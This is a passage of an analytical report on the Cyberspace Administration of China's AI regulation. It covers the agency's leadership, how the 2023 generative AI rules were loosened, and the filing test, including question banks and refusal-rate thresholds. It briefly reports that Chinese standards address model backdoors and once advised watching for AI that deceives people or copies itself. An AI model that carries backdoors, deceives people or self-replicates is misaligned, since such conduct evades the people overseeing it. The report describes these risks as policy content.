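# Development, security and content control in the AI rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China

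## The agency, its director and the goals they state

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's internet and content regulator. It sets limits on what websites, apps and platforms may publish, polices data security and privacy, and writes most of the country's binding rules on artificial intelligence. The agency wants to keep AI output within the Communist Party's political limits and prevent unrest, but it also wants a Chinese AI industry that can compete abroad. These aims can conflict, since every political test that a chatbot has to pass takes its developer time and money. Since 2023, when Chinese companies began to release services modelled on ChatGPT, the CAC has had to decide how much of one aim to give up for another.

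### One office with two names

The State Council, China's cabinet, created the agency in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, which is still its name in Chinese. At first it was little more than a second name for the State Council Information Office, itself the public name of a Party propaganda office. The Party raised the agency's standing in 2014 by making it the working office of a new leading group on cybersecurity. In 2018 the group became the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

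The same staff work under two names. As the CAC, they are a state regulator that issues binding rules, grants licences and imposes fines. As the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, they answer to the Party's Central Committee. The state role is more than nominal. In September 2026 the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun deputy director of the CAC in place of Niu Yibing, according to *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. But the Party's propaganda officials work inside the CAC, while an economic ministry that wanted looser AI rules would have to persuade them from outside.

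The agency also has authority over the China Internet Investment Fund, which holds "golden shares" (small stakes that carry special rights) in companies including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the AI developer SenseTime. It has authority over TC260 as well, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

Zhuang Rongwen has headed both halves of the agency since 2018. He was born in Fujian province in 1961 and worked in government there until he moved to the central government in 2010. He became a deputy director of the CAC in 2015. Since April 2018 he has also been a deputy head of the Party's Publicity Department, which runs propaganda. Every director of the CAC has also held that post.

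He was still in place on 1 December 2026, when the CAC's website carried his essay *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* ("Better serving the country and benefiting the people through governance of the online ecosystem") from *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, with an introduction that listed all three of his posts (Zhuang, 2026). He twice quotes Xi's warning that if the Party cannot pass the test of the internet, it cannot pass the test of staying in power.

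### The goals as the rules word them

The Interim Measures, the 2023 rules on generative AI, state the political goal most plainly. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve words that the Party adopted in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship for the individual. Taken literally, these words would rule out very little, and a developer could hardly test a model against a word such as "harmony".

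The list of banned content that follows the clause gives it its force. A service may not generate material that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, damages the country's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Most of these categories are older than generative AI. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 has a very similar list for anyone who uses the internet, and the CAC applied it to generative AI services.

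Social stability therefore appears in the rules as one item in a list of prohibitions. It also underlies a legal test that recurs throughout the CAC's AI rules. The test places extra duties on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning services that could shape what people think or help them to organise. It depends on a service's possible effect on the public, not on how advanced the technology is.

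For industry, the relevant wording is in Article 3 of the Interim Measures, under which the state gives equal weight to development and security and combines the promotion of innovation with governance by law. Zhuang uses the same "equal weight" formula in *Qiushi*, but adds that the technology has developed well "on the premise of holding the security bottom line". On that reading, the two are not quite equal, because the state encourages development once security is ensured.

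### What "security" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and English translations of the AI rules use both words. Its official meaning is much broader than readers familiar with debates about unreliable or dangerous models are likely to assume. Su (2026), a researcher at the Xinjiang Academy of Social Sciences, sets out the doctrine in *实现高质量发展与高水平安全良性互动* ("Achieving positive interaction between high-quality development and high-level security"), written for the newspaper *Economic Daily*. Su lists political, military, economic, financial, cultural, social, technological, cyber, food and ecological security, and presents them as parts of one whole.

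Under this doctrine a chatbot can be technically sound and still be insecure. For example, the CAC would find a serious fault in a chatbot that accurately described the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, even if engineers found nothing wrong with it. So when the agency promises to make AI "safe", it is promising to control political speech as well as to prevent leaks of personal data and faulty output.

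The same breadth also supports the opposite case. Su writes that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity of all, and that development provides the material strength on which security rests. An official who wants lighter rules can therefore argue that weak AI companies leave a country vulnerable. Because the formula supports either case, quoting it is weak evidence of the agency's priorities. The requirements the CAC imposes on companies, and those it drops, are better evidence.

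### The rules of 2022 and January 2023

Two sets of rules came before the generative AI rules, and both arose from concern about who or what steers public opinion. The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers the software that picks the next video, orders search results or fills a list of trending topics. By then such software chose much of what Chinese users read and watched, a task the Party had long reserved for editors it supervised. The rules require providers to favour "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", the Party's phrase for uplifting content. They forbid the use of fake accounts or doctored rankings to influence public opinion, and providers whose services meet the public opinion test must file details of their algorithms with the CAC.

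Besides addressing public opinion, the same rules restrict unfair price discrimination, protect delivery workers whose orders an algorithm assigns, and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Zhuang still describes a mix of dangers from algorithms in 2026, naming "information cocoons" (feeds that show people only more of what they already like), addiction and bias.

The second set of rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other software-generated media. Regulators feared that people would mistake fabricated footage or a cloned voice for the real thing, and that a rumour with convincing pictures would spread before the authorities could deny it. Providers must verify their users' identities, label output that could mislead the public and have a procedure for refuting rumours. No one may use the technology to make fake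 news.

The definition of deep synthesis includes text generation. ChatGPT had come out only weeks before, in November 2022, so the CAC already had a rule that covered chatbots when Chinese companies began building their own. It also had the main tools of its later AI policy, which were filing, labelling and a test based on influence over the public. Generative AI posed a harder problem, because a chatbot composes a new answer each time, while a recommendation algorithm ranks published items that a censor can inspect.

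### Zhuang's statements, 2023 to 2026

Zhuang's speeches and essays show which themes the CAC's leadership wanted to stress at the time, but unlike the agency's rules, they are not binding.

In June 2023, a few weeks before the final generative AI rules, he spoke at the Nishan Dialogue on Digital Civilisation in Qufu. He said that generative AI could affect every part of society and posed a new challenge for internet governance, and that the task was to "make sure AI is reliable and controllable". *China's cyberspace chief raises concerns over the power of generative AI*, Jiang's report for the *South China Morning Post*, lists the director's particular worries as the data behind the models, their "black box" nature and privacy. None of these is openly political, but Jiang adds that the government wanted to keep the technology from producing "unwanted" information. The CAC had not yet licensed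 any generative AI product, and Baidu and Alibaba were offering theirs as trials.

Zhuang's tone was different fourteen months later, in an August 2024 interview summarised in Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024). He talked at length about industry. He said the state would put resources into computing chips, algorithm frameworks and Chinese-language training text, and would encourage the use of AI in manufacturing, farming, education and health care. He also promised to improve the filing procedure for large models and lower companies' compliance costs, an admission that the CAC's own procedures were a burden.

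He kept all the controls, saying the authorities would speed up the use of new technologies "while effectively safeguarding ideological security". Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, quotes him from the same interview on the need to guard against abuse and keep generative AI "reliable and manageable". That wording is close to the Nishan phrase, and the difference may come only from translation.

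By December 2025 Zhuang was again putting supervision first, in a statement on the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2026 to 2030. *China plans tighter cyber, AI oversight under new five-year strategy, official says* (2025), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, reports that he promised an "inclusive and prudent" approach to AI. The phrase comes from the Interim Measures and usually signals tolerance towards a young industry. Yet nearly everything he listed under it was oversight: new supervisory frameworks, clearer safety obligations for companies, better monitoring of risks, labels on AI-generated content and safety guidelines for particular sectors. The emphasis on oversight may partly be because much of the statement dealt with cybersecurity and data protection.

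In June 2026 he published an essay on the digital economy in *Study of Xi Jinping Economic Thought*, a journal where one would expect growth to be the main theme. According to *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026), a note by the policy consultancy Trivium China, the essay focused on how to combine ambitions for growth with stronger defences against risk.

How he orders the goals depends a good deal on his audience. That same June he wrote about Xi's ten principles for internet work in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. The article, *以党的创新理论引领网络强国建设* ("Leading the building of a cyber power with the Party's innovative theory") (Zhuang, 2026), lists Party control of the internet first and coordinating development and security fourth. The fifth principle includes the maxim that being able to control the internet is "the hard truth". Five weeks later,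 on 24 July, he addressed officials from Asia-Pacific economies at an AI forum that the CAC had organised in Chengdu. *APEC人工智能高级别论坛在蓉举行 庄荣文王晓晖陈旭出席并致辞* (Fu, 2026), a report for the provincial news site Sichuan Online, records five principles from that speech. Innovation came first, shared benefits second, and "holding the bottom line", so that AI stays safe and controllable, third. Party control of the internet was not among the five.

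The *Qiushi* essay of December 2026 returns to the domestic order, putting Party leadership first and the promotion of "mainstream" opinion online second. It discusses AI most fully in the last of its five parts, on technology. Zhuang reports that in the five years to 2025 the agency's clean-up campaigns removed 828 million pieces of illegal or harmful information and acted against 170 million accounts. He writes that the agency, which once dealt mainly with information, now also deals with data, algorithms, large models and AI agents, and that it supervises the conduct of companies and users as well as content. The new risks he names include agents that make their own decisions and that criminals could exploit.

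Over these three and a half years, the promises to industry became more concrete, especially in 2024, and the list of technical risks grew longer. The demand that AI be controllable appeared in Qufu in 2023 and again in *Qiushi* in 2026. The concern with ideology also persisted, at least when Zhuang speaks to a Chinese audience.

Zhuang's personal role in this is hard to establish. TIME's *Zhuang Rongwen* (2024), a profile from the magazine's list of influential people in AI, credits him with "making history" through the generative AI rules and predicts that his decisions will help determine whether China keeps pace with its rivals. But its evidence consists of acts of the agency, such as a $1.2 billion fine on the ride-hailing company Didi in 2022 and a language model that a CAC research arm trained on Xi's political doctrine. Zhuang's published statements consist largely of set phrases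 from Xi, Party resolutions and the rules themselves. The CAC publishes little about its internal structure or staffing beyond short biographies of its leaders. Public sources give almost no sign of which clauses he pressed for, or whether he argued for a looser or stricter text.

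## How the 2023 generative AI rules were loosened, and why

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and took comments until 10 May. On 13 July it issued the final text, the Interim Measures, jointly with six other government bodies. The final text dropped or greatly weakened many of the duties companies had objected to, but kept the political duties.

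Stanford University's DigiChina translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has a copy of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The main differences are as follows.

| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures |
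| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve data on the same four counts (Art. 7) |
| After a bad output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the fault by retraining or similar means, and report it; no deadline (Art. 14) |
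| Real-name checks | Providers must require users' real identities (Art. 9) | No such clause; providers sign service agreements with registered users (Art. 9) |
| User profiling | Ban on profiling from users' inputs and usage (Art. 11) | No ban on profiling, but a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings and suspension; no fine (Art. 21) |
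| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt if the public has no access to the service (Art. 2) |
| Security assessment and filing | All services for the public (Art. 6) | Services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability (Art. 17) |
| Support for innovation | One short article (Art. 3) | Three longer articles (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |

### What the CAC dropped or softened

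The accuracy duties in the draft were close to impossible to meet. A language model composes its answers from patterns in text from the open internet, some of it wrong, so no developer could promise that every answer would be true. The final rules instead require providers to make an effort to improve accuracy. Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a move from strict compliance towards a negligence standard. On that reading, a provider that took suitable care would have a defence when its chatbot got a fact wrong. Providers must still use data from lawful sources, and the final Article 7 extends that duty to any existing model they build on.

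The three-month deadline mattered because training a large model is expensive, and under the draft any bad answer that a user reported could have triggered the deadline. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, read the final text as requiring providers only to stop, remove and report illegal content. But Article 14 still lists "model optimization training" among the ways to correct a fault. The CAC removed the deadline but kept the duty to correct faults, and it added a requirement to report illegal content to the authorities.

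The final rules also relaxed providers' duty to police users. Article 19 of the draft required providers to suspend or cut off anyone who broke the law, business ethics or "social virtue", including through spam or improper marketing. Article 14 of the final rules covers only illegal activities and lets providers start with a warning or a limit on functions. The duty to prevent addiction, which the draft applied to all users, now applies only to minors.

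Removing the draft's real-name clause probably changed little, because the clause had only referred to the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force, and the deep synthesis rules already required identity checks. However, Jia and Wang (2023) wrote in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, on the day the rules were released, that people could now "technically" use generative AI services anonymously.

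Dropping the ban on profiling was a more substantial change. The draft would have stopped companies from using what people tell a chatbot, such as details of an illness, a debt or a marriage, to work out what kind of customers they are. *Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence'* (Cai and Zhu, 2023) lists targeted marketing, user research and personalised services among the purposes of profiling. Companies may now pursue these purposes within the limits of the general privacy law.

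Deleting the fine was a friendly gesture that left the CAC's serious penalties intact. The fine was too small to deter a large company, with an upper limit of about $13,920 according to *China*, a July 2023 legal note from the Library of Congress. It also applied only where no other law set a penalty. Both versions of the rules refer violations first to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, the laws under which the CAC had heavily fined Didi a year earlier.

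The effect of the exemption for research and internal use depends on how one reads the draft. In DigiChina's translation, Article 2 of the draft covers researching, developing and using generative AI products, and also providing services to the public. On that reading, the rules would have covered a laboratory that never released anything. In their commentary on the draft, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng say they think this misreads the Chinese. In their view, the draft applied only to those who developed or used the technology *and* served the public with it.

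If they are right, the CAC clarified the scope of the rules more than it narrowed it. That still helped companies that were unsure of the scope. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) say in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development"), a note for the law firm Han Kun, that the exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development and reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI in their own offices. The exemption helps less with models that companies plan to release, because Article 7 governs how providers of public services handle their training data.

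The new articles on innovation go well beyond the draft, which supported "indigenous innovation" in a single sentence. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, graded by type of service. Article 5 encourages applications in every industry and cooperation between companies, universities and other bodies. Article 6 calls for public platforms for training data, shared computing resources and wider access to government data. None of these articles gives companies a right they could enforce in court, since their verbs are "encourage", "support" and "promote". Article 16 is closer to an instruction, directing regulators to develop methods "compatible with innovation and development".

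### What the CAC kept

If anything, the political clause in Article 4 became broader. The draft required AI output to "reflect" the core socialist values, while the final text requires both providers and users of a service to "uphold" them. The final text dropped one vague item from the list of banned content, material that "may upset economic order or social order", and added references to national security and interests, the nation's image and social stability. But it also ties the list to content that laws and regulations already prohibit, which gives companies a slightly firmer boundary.

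Providers also remain responsible for what their models generate. Article 9 treats them as producers of "online information content", a category from the CAC's 2019 rules on people and organisations that create and publish material online. Sun and Zeng point out that the category fits chatbots poorly, because the user's prompt triggers each answer. According to *China*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, providers must still police the use of their services, take down unlawful content and block users who generate it.

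The final rules kept the security assessment and filing, but only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. Seven Chinese scholars had proposed this limit, according to Sun and Zeng's commentary on the draft. How much it helps depends on how broadly the CAC interprets this category, which could plausibly include any general chatbot. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to serve the public. Sun and Zeng caution that some of them may have filed voluntarily to avoid trouble later.

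Inspections may even have become more intrusive. The draft required providers to describe their training data, annotation rules and algorithms. Article 19 of the final rules still requires them to explain these, and also to provide "necessary technical, data, and other supports". Sun and Zeng take this to mean that inspectors can demand the data and algorithms themselves, which the wording allows but does not explicitly say. The article also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

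### Pressures that were already there in April

The weak economy is the most common explanation for the softening. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that China's output grew by 3.1 percent in 2022, the second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for a time. Zhang adds that the campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. Leaders who now wanted those companies to invest and hire had reason to avoid another shock.

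ChatGPT was a second reason to loosen the rules. Despite years of heavy state and private investment, Chinese developers had fallen behind American ones in a technology that anyone could try. The US government had also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Singer and Sheehan judge that these controls ultimately had a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. But nobody knew that at the time, and the controls looked like a threat to the industry's existence.

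These pressures do not easily explain the loosening, because they all existed when the CAC wrote its strict draft. The chip controls were six months old by then, and the next round, in October 2023, came three months after the final rules. The growth figure for 2022 was also known, and ChatGPT had prompted the rules. Youth unemployment had been rising for years, and the June figure came too late to account for the CAC's own decision. According to the order that issued the Interim Measures, a CAC meeting approved them on 23 May.

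The controls could still have mattered as a constant pressure. A company that could no longer count on buying the best chips had a stronger case against any rule that wasted computing power, such as the duty to retrain within three months. The final text offers slight evidence for this. The draft's article on innovation mentioned algorithms, frameworks, software and computing resources, but not chips. Article 6 of the Interim Measures mentions chips twice, once as a field for independent innovation and once among the "safe and reliable" products that it encourages developers to adopt. Someone involved in the revision evidently had the chip supply in mind. That concern explains the added references to chips better than it explains the end of the profiling ban, which has nothing to do with hardware.

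The economic explanation has wider support, because the CAC was also easing rules that had little to do with AI. In September 2023, after complaints from companies and investors, it proposed exempting most business transfers of data abroad from security assessments.

### What changed between April and July

One new factor after the draft was published was an instruction from Xi Jinping. At a Politburo meeting he chaired on 28 April, before the CAC approved the final text, he called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI, for an "innovation ecosystem" and for attention to guarding against risk. The official questions and answers on the Interim Measures give this statement as the first reason for the rules. Chinese officials routinely cite Xi, and his statement supports caution as well as growth. Still, it puts development before risk, and Xi chairs the commission that the CAC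 serves.

The other new element was organised criticism of the draft. Singer and Sheehan call the response unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while large companies lobbied in private. Singer and Sheehan single out Baidu, which had a product at stake because it had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft. Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes tied to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One institute affiliated with that ministry had written standards for generative AI with more than 40 organisations, including Baidu and SenseTime, which gave companies another way to reach the government.

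Several of the changes closely match the objections. Lawyers and industry representatives had said that nobody could guarantee the truth of training data, and the CAC dropped the guarantee. It also narrowed the security assessment, as the seven scholars had asked. Cai and Zhu present the softer rules on accuracy and personal information as a response to critics too. This doesn't prove that the criticism caused the changes, since the drafters might have noticed without any lobbying that a guarantee of truth was unworkable. But unlike slow growth, the criticism can explain why the CAC changed these particular clauses.

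It also fits earlier practice. Sheehan (2024) shows in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that scholars, journalists and companies had shaped the CAC's first two sets of AI rules. Companies had persuaded regulators to replace "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis".

The role of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, is harder to judge. It is listed second of the seven signatories, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat this as a sign of its growing power, because the order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Zhang also sees the NDRC and the ministries for science and industry as a counterweight to the CAC, and says the final text appears to be a compromise reached after intense negotiation.

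Two facts weaken this evidence. Joint signature was not new, since the CAC had also drafted its two earlier sets of AI rules alone and then issued them with other ministries. And the ministries listed after the CAC follow the State Council's customary order, which puts the NDRC before education, science, industry and public security, so its second place may reflect only protocol. The NDRC's signature is still significant, because it had signed neither of the earlier sets of rules. An economic ministry with good reason to prefer lighter rules now had to agree to the text.

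No public document shows which clauses the ministries asked for, or when. If the text that the CAC approved on 23 May had already been loosened, the agency made most of its concessions within two weeks of the end of the comment period, which would suggest that the critics and the Politburo had the most influence. If the main changes came in the seven weeks before the signing on 10 July, the NDRC and the other ministries had more influence. In either case, the economy and the rivalry with the United States probably made the leadership willing to listen to the critics, who told it what to change.

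### A signal to industry or a burden on it

Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the Interim Measures work mainly as a message. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that laws influence people by informing them and helping them to coordinate, as well as by threatening punishment. Investors in 2023 had heard conflicting things about AI from different parts of the Chinese state. A text that seven agencies had agreed on was more credible than a speech, because such agreement was hard to reach. It signalled to companies that the supporters of growth were prevailing, and to regulators and judges, who have wide discretion and watch for cues from above, that they should be lenient with the industry.

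The sequence of announcements fits Zhang's argument. Premier Li Qiang met the leading internet companies on 12 July, and Jia and Wang note that the NDRC endorsed several of their technology projects, particularly in AI. The Interim Measures came out on 13 July. The articles on innovation also support the argument, since they create almost no enforceable rights or duties and are hard to explain except as a statement of intent.

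Zhang also argues that the measures do little to protect the public. Article 7, for instance, forbids providers to infringe intellectual property rights when they train models, but does not specify whether training on a copyrighted book infringes them, a question authors and AI companies were disputing in several countries. Dropping the ban on profiling and softening the accuracy duties also weakened protection. Some protections survived. Users can ask to see, correct or delete their personal information under Article 11, and can complain under Article 15. Article 4 requires measures against discrimination, and the final version added health to the grounds it lists. However, much of this repeats older laws, which is part of Zhang's argument.

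She acknowledges that her argument is limited because the measures are "interim". The government did not commit itself for long, so investors should give the signal less weight. She describes a two-track policy that is friendly to industry but strict about content, and she does not claim that the CAC relaxed its control of information.

A developer might reply that the strict track is the more burdensome one. Article 4 requires a company to keep banned political content out of its service's answers, even though it cannot foresee what those answers will be. The company is responsible under Article 9 if it fails, and Article 14 requires it to correct the fault and report it. Article 17 adds an assessment and a filing. Zhang herself writes that this made China the only country to require a licence for launching such services, and cites lawyers who found the assessment more demanding than earlier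 ones for online services. Shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Singer and Sheehan, who think the final rules were genuinely looser, call the technical standards that followed clearer but "still highly burdensome".

Both arguments hold, but for different provisions. The CAC relaxed the rules most on duties that protect users from companies, such as the profiling ban, and on duties that no company could have met. It relaxed them least where a chatbot might produce text that the Party does not want the public to read. A start-up that sold a tool to factories gained a great deal from the revision, because Article 2 exempted it from the rules. A company with a chatbot for the general public gained a looser accuracy standard and more time to correct its model, but it still needed the CAC's approval.

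## The political content test before release

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service that meets the public opinion test, but gives almost no detail about either. Companies find the details in local government guides and in technical standards from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public.

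### From application to approval

The company first has to work out whether the rules cover its product. The exemption for internal use does not apply, because the chatbot is for the public. Article 17 sets no minimum number of users, so launching without a filing would be risky.

The Guangzhou city government describes the next steps in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* ("Guide to algorithm filing, large-model filing and registration in Guangzhou"). The company gets a form from the CAC's provincial office, assesses its own model and writes a report. It sends the office the report, along with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its content filters on and one with them off, so officials can also see the model's unfiltered output.

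The provincial office reads the documents and runs its own tests. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and applies again. Otherwise it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time. The CAC then either issues a filing number or rejects the application, in which case the company has to start again. The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, ordinarily means putting something on record, but in practice the company is asking for permission, because it has to wait for both offices to agree.

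The company must also file its algorithm online under the rules of 2022 and 2023. According to Han Kun (2023), the deep synthesis rules impose this duty on both companies that run a service and those that supply the underlying technology.

A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model registers with the local CAC office and does not have to submit a security assessment report. Once the product is live, it must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

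### What the test measures

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) translated the law into numerical requirements. A national standard with almost the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, kept most of them. The Standardization Administration of China and the market regulator issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Companies helped to write both documents. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry were among the drafters of the 2025 standard.

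Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, from inciting subversion to spreading "false and harmful information". Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

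The main question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group.

Content control begins with the training data. The company samples each source before and after collecting from it, and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It may use foreign data if it combines them "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither document specifies a ratio. It then filters the remaining data and checks the result. The main checks are as follows.

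| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% clean |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
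| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90 percent mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. It applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has removed or replaced an answer, so users should see a smaller share of bad answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the Guangzhou company draws 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. Its chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. Three imaginary versions of the chatbot would fare as follows.

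| Version | Forbidden questions refused | Permitted questions refused | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks anything that sounds political | 299 (99.7%) | 60 (20%) | Fails, with 45 wrongful refusals too many |
| Has few filters | 270 (90%) | 3 (1%) | Fails, 15 refusals short |
| Distinguishes between similar questions | 289 (96.3%) | 11 (3.7%) | Passes |

The test allows a model to answer up to 5 percent of the questions it should refuse, and to refuse up to 5 percent of the questions it should answer. Without the second limit, the safest choice for a developer would be a model that refuses political questions broadly, even if it turned away students who wanted help with history homework. To meet both limits, the model has to distinguish a question about how China's legislature works from a request for a leaflet against it.

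In practice the company needs a margin, because 300 questions is a small sample. A model that wrongly answers 5 percent of all forbidden questions would pass a random draw a little more than half the time, while one that wrongly answers 3 percent would pass about 98 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to wrongful refusals.

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The Party has an official account of many of these subjects. A chatbot that avoided them all would fail the test, but its answers must not harm the country's image. The cap therefore pushes developers towards approved answers on subjects that would be easier to avoid.

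### How binding the numbers are

A company that misses a mark does not automatically fail. Under the 2024 document, it could report that it met the requirements "partially", explain the shortfall and set out a plan to fix it. The main text of the 2025 standard keeps the 90 percent mark and requires an answer to every question that is not extreme or an obvious attempt to elicit illegal content. But the standard puts the refusal rates and question bank sizes in an appendix marked "for reference".

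The whole standard is formally a recommendation, as James Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. But the standard's introduction lists supporting filing and registration as one of its purposes. Officials can reject an application, so a company has good reason to meet even a recommended number. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce its stricter clauses in an industry with such fierce competition and rapid model updates.

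The 2025 standard also omits several clauses from the 2024 document. One required companies that build on another developer's model to use a filed one, and another banned training on information that China blocks online. The 2024 document required companies to suspend users who entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day, but the standard lets each company choose the number. The standard adds clauses on models that run on a phone or other device, and on hidden "backdoors" that could make a model misbehave.

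The 2024 document also advised companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it included no test for these abilities, and the 2025 standard omits the advice. James Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security faults, and do less to prevent catastrophes.

### What the filing numbers show

The CAC publishes running totals of the services that complete the process.

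| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | 64 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The filing totals for 2023 and 2024 come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). The 2024 registrations come from MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025), and the 2025 totals from its *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June figures come from the business news outlet Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

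The CAC added 238 filings in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew even faster, with 520 added in those ten months, and outnumbered new filings for the first time. More and more Chinese AI products seem to be built on models the CAC has already examined.

Singer and Sheehan take the rise in filings in 2024 as a sign that the government had become confident that it could control what models produce. They report that specialised CAC teams audited companies and focused on how often models gave "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. Officials may well have become more confident, but the totals would also have risen if more companies had applied.

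Local governments gave companies a reason to file. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* ("Compliance filing guide for generative AI services") (2026), which the Beijing Culture and Entertainment Law Society supported, lists dozens of local rewards. Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area and the city of Jiaxing each pay 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for a newly filed model. These rewards may have led some companies to file services that they would otherwise have left unfinished or kept in-house.

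The totals cannot show how hard the test is, because the CAC counts only products that pass. A model that passed after a year of revisions counts the same as one that passed at the first attempt, and abandoned products are not counted. One of the guide's stated aims is to spare companies repeated revisions and returned papers, so some applications do have problems.

There is also no useful total to compare the filings with. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months, while 240 services completed a filing. Most of the new companies probably never needed one, and the figures do not show how many tried. The list also includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and each counts the same as a specialised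 tool with few users.

### What Chinese models say about politics

The most direct evidence on the models' answers comes from Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked.

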